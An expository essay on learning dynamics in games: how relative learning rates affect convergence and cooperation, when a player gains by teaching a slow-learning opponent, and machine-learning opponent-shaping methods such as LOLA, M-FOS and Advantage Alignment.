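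Let X and Y be the amounts by which Row's and Column's probabilities of heads exceed one half. Row's payoff is 4XY, and the equilibrium strategy always earns zero, so Row is winning whenever X and Y have the same sign. Let s be the slow rate and f the fast one. While Row is winning, the limiting equation is

dX/dt = 4sY and dY/dt = −4fX,

which keeps fX² + sY² constant. Suppose the players start this part of the path at X = 0 and Y = D. When they reach Y = 0, X is D√(s/f), so they are closer to equilibrium than before. Row now starts losing and the two rates swap, which shrinks the distance by the same factor over the next quarter turn. With f = 4s, the distance halves every quarter turn and falls to a sixteenth over a full lap.

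At small fixed rates, this easily outweighs the outward drift from simultaneous steps. Nobody has to assign the roles, because the players swap them four times per lap. But each player has to know whether it is winning, which in this version requires knowing an equilibrium strategy.

Bowling and Veloso (2002), in *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate*, prove that two gradient players who both use the rule converge in games where each player has two actions. Their evidence for larger games is experimental.

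### Different rates, different equilibria

In games with several equilibria, relative learning rates can determine which one the players reach. Chasnov and colleagues simulated a game with two stable equilibria, in which two players each choose a point on a circle. Each does better close to its own preferred point and far from the other player. From two of the starts they tested, players with equal rates reached the same equilibrium whether both rates were 0.171 or both were 0.017. When one player used 0.171 and the other 0.017, the players could reach the other equilibrium from the same starts.

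This example doesn't support Chasnov and colleagues' conclusion that it seems best to be the slower player. When the players learn at equal rates, they reach an equilibrium where their costs, which they want to keep low, are −0.97 and −1.70. At the other equilibrium, both costs are higher, at −0.32 and −1.29. The players reach this worse equilibrium from one of the two starts when player 1 is slow, and from the other start when player 2 is slow, so the slow player does worse in both cases than with equal rates.

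Their other example fits better with the idea that a slow player keeps its starting position. Four vehicles have to cross a circle without colliding, and each starts with the route it would take alone. Changing which vehicle learned slowly changed the equilibrium the vehicles reached. Chasnov and colleagues suggest that a vehicle might learn slowly to stay closer to its original plan.

Slowing a player down can also make a stable Nash equilibrium unstable, as further simulations in the same paper show. In the limiting equation, if each player's payoff curves downwards in their own choice, this can happen only when there are more than two players or some player chooses more than one number.

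### Slow learners and cooperation

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, find that a mixture of fast and slow learners can sustain cooperation where players who learn at the same rate can't. They study a repeated *prisoner's dilemma*. In each round, a player can accept a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. If the players met only once, neither would do this.

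Each player cooperates with probability p after its opponent cooperated and with probability q after its opponent defected. Wolfe and Plotkin call p reciprocity and q forgiveness. In every round of learning, each of 2,500 players plays against the whole population and takes a gradient step to increase its own average payoff. They start with random strategies, and b = 1 and c = 1/2.

When all the players had a learning rate of 0.2, they ended up always defecting and earned almost nothing. When their rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, they converged towards *generous tit-for-tat*. Players with this strategy almost always return cooperation, and in this case they forgive about half of all defections. They each earn almost 1/2 per round, close to the most that everyone could earn together.

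An extra act of cooperation lowers a player's payoff by c, and the opponent's response adds b × (p − q), where p and q are the opponent's values. The player gains only if p − q is greater than c/b. In the random starting population, p − q is zero on average, so all the players begin to cooperate less, and the fast learners soon defect almost all the time.

Once most players defect, there is little cooperation left to return, so lowering p hardly affects a player's payoff. Slow learners who started with a high p therefore lose their forgiveness but keep most of their reciprocity. Players get higher payoffs by cooperating with them, and if there are enough of them, the rest of the population gradually becomes cooperative again.

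Wolfe and Plotkin checked this by changing the learning rates at the point where forgiveness had disappeared. A population that had learned at varied rates still became cooperative when all its members switched to the same low rate, and one that had learned at equal rates still ended in defection when its rates became varied. By then, the outcome depended largely on how many players still had a high p.

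Varied rates also helped populations recover from disturbances. Wolfe and Plotkin disturbed random parts of cooperative populations in 500 simulations with varied rates and 500 with equal rates. Populations with varied rates always recovered full reciprocity, and those with equal rates never did.

They prove conditions under which a population without forgiveness moves towards defection or reciprocity, but they show the full path to generous tit-for-tat only in simulations. With only 10 players the outcomes were mixed, and when b was too small compared with c, no amount of variation in learning rates led to cooperation. A population with equal rates also became cooperative when small random errors disturbed its gradient steps, although two noisy learners on their own still ended up defecting.

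## When it pays to ignore one's influence on opponents

Mailath (1998) describes the players in evolutionary models as naive in two ways. They don't see that their own behavior may affect what opponents do later, and they usually forget that opponents are adjusting too. When learning rates are small, players lose little by forgetting that opponents are adjusting, because an opponent who learns slowly barely changes from one round to the next. But they may still lose more by ignoring their own influence on what opponents do later.

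A game from Fudenberg and Levine's 1998 book shows the difference. Player 1 chooses the row and player 2 the column, and each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| D | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Player 1 gets one more from D than from U whatever player 2 does, so a myopic player 1 always plays D. Player 2 then learns to play L, which brings them to the game's only Nash equilibrium, where player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. If player 1 always plays U instead, player 2 learns to play R, and player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 2.

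### How long the lesson takes

Let b be the probability that player 2 assigns to U. Player 2 expects 1 − b from L and 2b from R, so it switches to R once b passes 1/3. Suppose that b starts at zero and in each round moves a fraction η of the way towards what player 1 has just played. After n rounds of U,

b = 1 − (1 − η)ⁿ.

This passes 1/3 after 4 rounds at η = 0.1 and after 41 rounds at η = 0.01. Player 1 earns 1 instead of 2 during those rounds, and 3 instead of 2 in every later round.

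Whether that is a good trade depends on player 1's *discount factor* δ, the weight it gives to a payoff one round from now compared with the same payoff today. If we scale the total so that 2 in every round counts as 2, teaching is worth

(1 − δⁿ) × 1 + δⁿ × 3 = 1 + 2δⁿ,

which is more than 2 if δⁿ is above one half. Player 1 should therefore teach if δ is above about 0.841 at η = 0.1, or above about 0.983 at η = 0.01.

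For small η, the lesson takes about ln(1.5)/η rounds, or 0.41/η. If we write δ as e^(−r), where r is the discount rate per round, δⁿ is above one half when rn is below ln 2. So teaching beats always playing D when

r < (ln 2 / ln 1.5) × η ≈ 1.7η.

A myopic player does better than one who follows this plan only if r is higher than that. With a learning rate ten times smaller, teaching the opponent takes ten times as long, but a player who is ten times as patient will still do it.

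Player 1 can also do better than playing U forever. Once player 2 has switched, player 1 can play D in most rounds and U just often enough to keep b above 1/3. At small learning rates, playing U in slightly more than a third of rounds is enough, and player 1 earns nearly 3.67 per round on average. Playing myopically is better than this plan only if r is above about 2.4η. Player 2 earned 2 per round when player 1 stuck to U, but now earns only about 0.67, less than its equilibrium payoff of 1.

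However, player 1 may not be sure that player 2 is learning. Suppose there is a 50% chance that player 2 will always choose L, and that player 1 would go back to D after n unsuccessful rounds. The simple plan of playing U is then worthwhile only if r is below about η.

### A small influence that lasts

The formula for one round's payoffs in an earlier section couldn't show any of this, because player 2 doesn't respond to a move until the next round. Playing U once instead of D raises b by η in the next round. New observations then wear the effect down by the factor 1 − η per round, so its total over all later rounds is

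η + η(1 − η) + η(1 − η)² + … = 1.

The total is the same at every learning rate. A slow learner is harder to move, but it also takes longer to forget. Discounting changes this, because much of a slow learner's response comes late. The discounted total is

ηδ / (1 − δ(1 − η)) ≈ η/(η + r).

With δ = 0.99, it is 0.91 at η = 0.1, 0.50 at η = 0.01 and 0.09 at η = 0.001. A player can safely ignore this influence if η is small compared with r, but it is not enough for η to be small compared with 1.

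### Impatience and lock-in

Ordinary interest rates are too low to justify ignoring one's influence on rivals in most markets. A firm that discounts profits at 5% a year gives profits 14 years away about half the weight of profits today. If its payoffs were those of the game above, it should teach any rival whose play it could change in less than 14 years, whether the two meet daily or monthly.

Discounting future payoffs is a better reason to ignore one's influence on opponents when the game could end soon. If there is a 10% chance after each round that the players never meet again, even a player who doesn't mind waiting has a discount factor of 0.9. That is high enough to make teaching worthwhile at η = 0.1 but not at η = 0.01.

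Opponents who use fictitious play become harder to teach as they gain experience, because each new round changes their beliefs less. If player 2 weighs all past rounds equally and has seen 100 rounds of D, player 1 needs to play 51 rounds of U to change player 2's mind. After 1,000 rounds of D, player 1 needs 501. So for a player with any fixed discount factor below 1, teaching eventually stops being worthwhile, although a patient player can avoid this problem by starting early.

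Fudenberg and Levine's book combines impatience with *lock-in*, where players can't change their choices for some time, perhaps because they have signed a contract or built a factory. If both players choose only once every K rounds, and player 2 also updates b only then, teaching takes K times as long, so the limit on r falls from 1.7η to 1.7η/K. At η = 0.1 and K = 10, player 1 needs a discount factor of about 0.983, instead of 0.841, for teaching to be worthwhile.

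Lock-in can also make influence more valuable. A Cournot firm that has to fix its output for years, while its rival can adjust every month, should choose 6 like the leader in the previous section, because the rival will respond long before the firm can change its output. Or suppose that player 2 in the game above revises its action every ten rounds and considers only player 1's action in the latest round. Player 1 can then play D nine times and U just before each revision. Each U lowers player 1's payoff by 1 in that round but leads player 2 to play R for the next ten, and player 1 gets 2 more in each of those rounds than if player 2 had played L.

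### Large anonymous populations

Random matching with strangers weakens the influence itself, so it can justify myopia even for very patient players. Suppose player 1 faces one of N opponents at random each round, while the rest face other people in player 1's role, who all play D. Player 1 benefits from influencing an opponent only when the two meet again, so its influence is worth at most 1/N of what it would be with a single opponent. Player 1 also can't teach any of the opponents, because each sees its U only about once in N rounds, so b averages only 1/N in the long run.

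Fudenberg and Takahashi (2011), in *Heterogeneous beliefs and local information in stochastic fictitious play*, point out that earlier work justified myopia by appealing to large populations but assumed that everyone in the same role had the same beliefs. Models with this assumption often didn't match the justification, because in a population of strangers each person sees only their own matches, so beliefs can differ.

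These differences can last. Fudenberg and Takahashi give an example in which players want to choose a different action from their partner, and each best-responds to what they saw in the previous round. If k players start with A and the rest with B, then k players choose B in the next round and the rest choose A, and the numbers keep swapping. If everyone saw all the matches, they would all switch together between A and B, unless they started evenly split. Fudenberg and Takahashi also find conditions under which beliefs converge with smooth fictitious play, and the population then behaves in the long run as if there were one player in each role. When all the players belong to a single population, it has to be large compared with how sharply their smoothed best responses change, because nobody plays against themselves and so any two players in a small population face noticeably different sets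 of opponents.

Even in a large population, a player may have reason to consider its influence on opponents. Ellison (1997), in *Learning from Personal Experience*, adds one rational player to a population of people who learn from their own matches, and finds that this player sometimes has a reason not to be myopic, because the people it influences go on to influence others.

For example, suppose that two players earn 2 each if they both choose A, 1 each if they both choose B, and 0 if they differ. Players normally best-respond to the average of their last two opponents' choices, so meeting an A-player makes them choose A for the next two rounds. If everyone starts with B except one player who always chooses A, the number of A-players grows by about 62% per round while they are still rare. In a population of a million, A takes over in about 30 rounds, and the player who always chooses A benefits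 if their discount factor is above roughly 0.97. In a population of a thousand, A takes over only about 14 rounds sooner.

Slower learning would stop the contagion in this example. People who remembered their last 20 opponents would have to meet A seven times before switching, and one stubborn player in a large population could hardly cause that. However, *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (Schipper, 2021) reports Ellison's result that in one game, with three actions per player and learners with limited memory, teaching can become more effective as the population grows.

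### What a teacher can guarantee

Schipper asks whether players would want to keep using a learning rule that leads to equilibrium. He considers uncoupled rules, which don't use the opponent's payoffs, and requires that two players who follow them reach a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. He shows that no such rule is a best response to itself across all two-player games.

His counterexample uses two games between Rowena and Colin that differ only in what Rowena earns from high output. Each cell lists Rowena's payoff first and Colin's second.

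| | Colin: low output | Colin: medium output |
|---|---|---|
| Rowena: medium output, either game | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| Rowena: high output, game 1 | 17, 7 | 14, 6 |
| Rowena: high output, game 2 | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

In game 1, high output is always better for Rowena, so she learns to play high and her opponent learns to play low. In game 2, a rounded version of a Cournot duopoly, medium output is always better for her, and both players learn to choose it and earn 13 each.

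But Colin's payoffs are the same in both games, and his rule uses only those payoffs and past play. If Rowena acts in game 2 as she would in game 1, Colin can't tell the difference and learns to choose low output. Rowena earns 15 instead of 13, and Colin earns 7.

Schipper proves that the same trick works in almost every two-player game with a pure equilibrium. A teacher can get at least the leader's payoff from a Stackelberg equilibrium by pretending to have different payoffs, under which the leader's action is always its best choice. In some games this is no better than the ordinary equilibrium payoff, but averaged over all games it is strictly better.

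The result covers potential games and games in which each player has two actions, and learning usually works well in both. Colin's rule also doesn't have to lead to a pure equilibrium. In a version of matching pennies where Rowena wins 2 instead of 1 when both show heads, she earns 0.2 per round if both players learn the equilibrium, but 0.25 if she behaves as she would in the ordinary game.

Rowena doesn't need to know Colin's payoffs in advance. She can pretend to be in one game after another, watch what he settles on in each, and then pick the pretence that gives her the highest payoff. For this to work, Schipper assumes that Colin's rule stays the same and uses only a limited number of past rounds, while Rowena remembers more. But in some simple classes of games, she has nothing to gain from teaching. In a *common interest game*, for example, one outcome is better for both players than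 every other, and a suitable learning rule leads them to it.

Partial best response doesn't satisfy all of Schipper's requirements, because it can fail to reach a pure equilibrium even in the matching game. But a player who uses it still settles on the best response to an opponent who keeps playing one action, so a teacher can lead that player in the same way.

Schipper's main results concern long-run average payoffs, which aren't reduced by what a player gives up while teaching an opponent, however long the teaching takes. He extends his impossibility result to discounted payoffs only in the limit as the discount factor δ approaches 1. In the first game of this section, therefore, both sides can be right. Teaching is worthwhile at any learning rate above zero if the player is patient enough, but at any discount factor below 1 it isn't worthwhile if the opponent learns slowly enough.

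Fudenberg and Levine also reject Schipper's standard for judging learning rules. They find it unsatisfactory to explain how people reach equilibrium in one game by assuming they are already in equilibrium in a larger game of choosing rules. In their view, a learning rule can be plausible without being optimal, as long as no fairly obvious and simple alternative does better.

That defence is more convincing for complicated games than for the one with U and D, where "always play U" is about as simple as a rule can be. Some people do find such alternatives. Schipper cites an experiment by Duersch and colleagues in which people played against computers programmed to learn, and some of the people used strategies resembling teaching. In another experiment, by Terracol and Vaksmann, people gave up some immediate payoff to change what their opponents would do later.

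### Programs that shape their opponents

In machine learning, researchers have built the opponent's learning into a player's own update rule. Foerster and colleagues proposed the best-known version in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), or LOLA. Instead of climbing its current payoff, a LOLA player climbs the payoff it would get after the opponent had taken one ordinary gradient step. Its slope is

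own slope + α × (effect of the opponent's strategy on own payoff) × (effect of own strategy on the opponent's slope),

where α is the learning rate it assumes the opponent to have.

*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) distinguishes two reasons for a player to look ahead. One is to anticipate the opponent's next step, as in the forecasting methods described earlier. The other is to shape that step, which means changing its direction, and this is the purpose of LOLA's extra term.

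In the game with U and D, suppose that both players use gradient steps. Player 1's own slope towards U is always −1, so an ordinary gradient player ends up at D. The chance that player 2 chooses R affects player 1's payoff at a rate of 2, and player 1's chance of U affects player 2's slope at a rate of 3. A LOLA player's slope is therefore

−1 + 6α,

and it moves towards U only if α is above 1/6. If player 2's learning rate is 0.1 or 0.01 and player 1 sets α to the same value, player 1 still ends up at D.

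LOLA misses the benefit of teaching a slow learner here because it counts only one step of the opponent's learning. As long as player 2 mixes between L and R, a change in its strategy also carries over into later rounds. A player with discount rate r should therefore count an influence of about η/r instead of η. At η = 0.01 and δ = 0.99, η/r is about 1, easily enough to make U worthwhile. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* notes that α need not equal the opponent's real learning rate, so a LOLA player could use this higher value.

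LOLA can make both players better off. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) recounts that LOLA players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma learn with high probability to play tit-for-tat, cooperating after the other player cooperates and defecting after it defects. Because each player rewards the other's cooperation, two self-interested learners can end up cooperating.

But LOLA assumes that the opponent is an ordinary gradient learner, which is false when two LOLA players meet. *COLA* (2022) calls their behavior "arrogant", because each expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return. LOLA players may also move away from stable points where ordinary learners would stay.

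Both problems appear in Cournot's market. Against an ordinary gradient learner, a LOLA firm with α = 0.5 sells 6 and earns 18, exactly as a leader would. At α = 0.1 it sells only about 4.3 and earns 16.5. If both firms use LOLA with α = 0.5, they end up like the two would-be leaders in the previous section, each earning less than if both had ignored their influence.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a later method, M-FOS, which treats shaping as a learning problem of its own. The program observes how its actions change the opponent's updates and learns to shape the opponent over the long term, so it can account for influence that builds up slowly. M-FOS players have beaten LOLA players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but the method is hard to scale because it needs two linked agents. A successor, Shaper, replaces them with a single neural network that has a memory.

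Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs less machinery and works with more than two players. As *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) explains, it changes only the *advantage*, a measure of how much better an action is than the player's usual behavior in the same situation. Player i replaces its advantage at time t with

own advantage now + βγ × (discounted sum of own past advantages) × (sum of the others' advantages now),

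where β sets the strength of shaping and γ is the discount factor. If things have gone better than usual for the player so far, the extra term favors actions that help the others, and if they have gone worse, it favors actions that hurt them. The others can then gain by treating the player well. With γ = 0 the extra term disappears, and the player is myopic again.
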